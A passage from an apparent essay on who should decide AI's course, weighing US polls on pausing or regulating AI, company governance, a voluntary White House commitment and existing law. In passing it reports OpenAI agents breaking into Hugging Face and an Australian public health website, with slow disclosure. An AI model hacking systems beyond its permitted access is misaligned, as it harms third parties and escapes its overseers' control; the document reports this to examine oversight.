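These results suggest that most Americans are uneasy about the present course, but they show much less clearly what people want instead. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, although the two policies are incompatible. When Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, fewer than a third chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*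 also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Campaigners can easily overstate what such figures show. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, says in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The survey found that 5% supported the status quo, but the other 95% would include people with no opinion and people who would be happy with the same race under slightly stricter rules.

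Support for AI in government should be interpreted with the same care. In the 2021 survey, 51% of Europeans would have replaced some politicians with AI, which may reflect their opinion of politicians as much as their opinion of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten Americans thought their government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Someone could consistently give both answers, for example by wanting a program to allocate road repairs without corruption and a person to be able to switch it off.

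Many people can also share an opinion without holding it strongly. Navigator Research found that two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21% put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The 21% was up from 7% in December 2025, so AI is quickly becoming a higher priority, and people's views may still change as they learn more.

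Well-made polls can refute claims about the public, and they have refuted the claim that Americans support an unregulated race to superintelligence. But even an accurate poll of 1,000 people doesn't authorise anything, because the participants haven't debated the question or taken responsibility for the result, and the rest of the population hasn't voted. American polls also can't show what people in Nigeria or Indonesia would accept. The proper role of polls is to show legislatures that the question deserves a real decision.

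### Who decides now

At present, AI companies mostly make this judgement themselves. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, and a trust whose members have no direct financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its board. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. The foundation and the trust might make directors consider more than profit, but the public cannot vote any of these people out.

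Their staff can't always correct them either. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments outside the United States have even less influence. According to Görgen, another OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's public health system in June. The company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

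Those incidents led to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined. Each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, assign a team to prevent them from hacking other systems, hire an external auditor, and have a committee of its board read the reports.

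The commitment is voluntary, and the government announced no means of enforcement, though Trump said about ten people might watch over the whole enterprise. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. External audits are better than none, and the text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". But an auditor who finds a serious danger reports to the company that hired her, and that company can keep going. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

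Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create another industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It might write good technical rules, since its members understand the systems, but it would also let the companies with the most to lose decide what counts as an incident.

Existing law limits the companies. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. People who are harmed can also sue, and a legal group has sued OpenAI under Californian law over the Hugging Face break-in. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and they could offer little if it were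 worldwide and permanent. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it starts building superintelligence.
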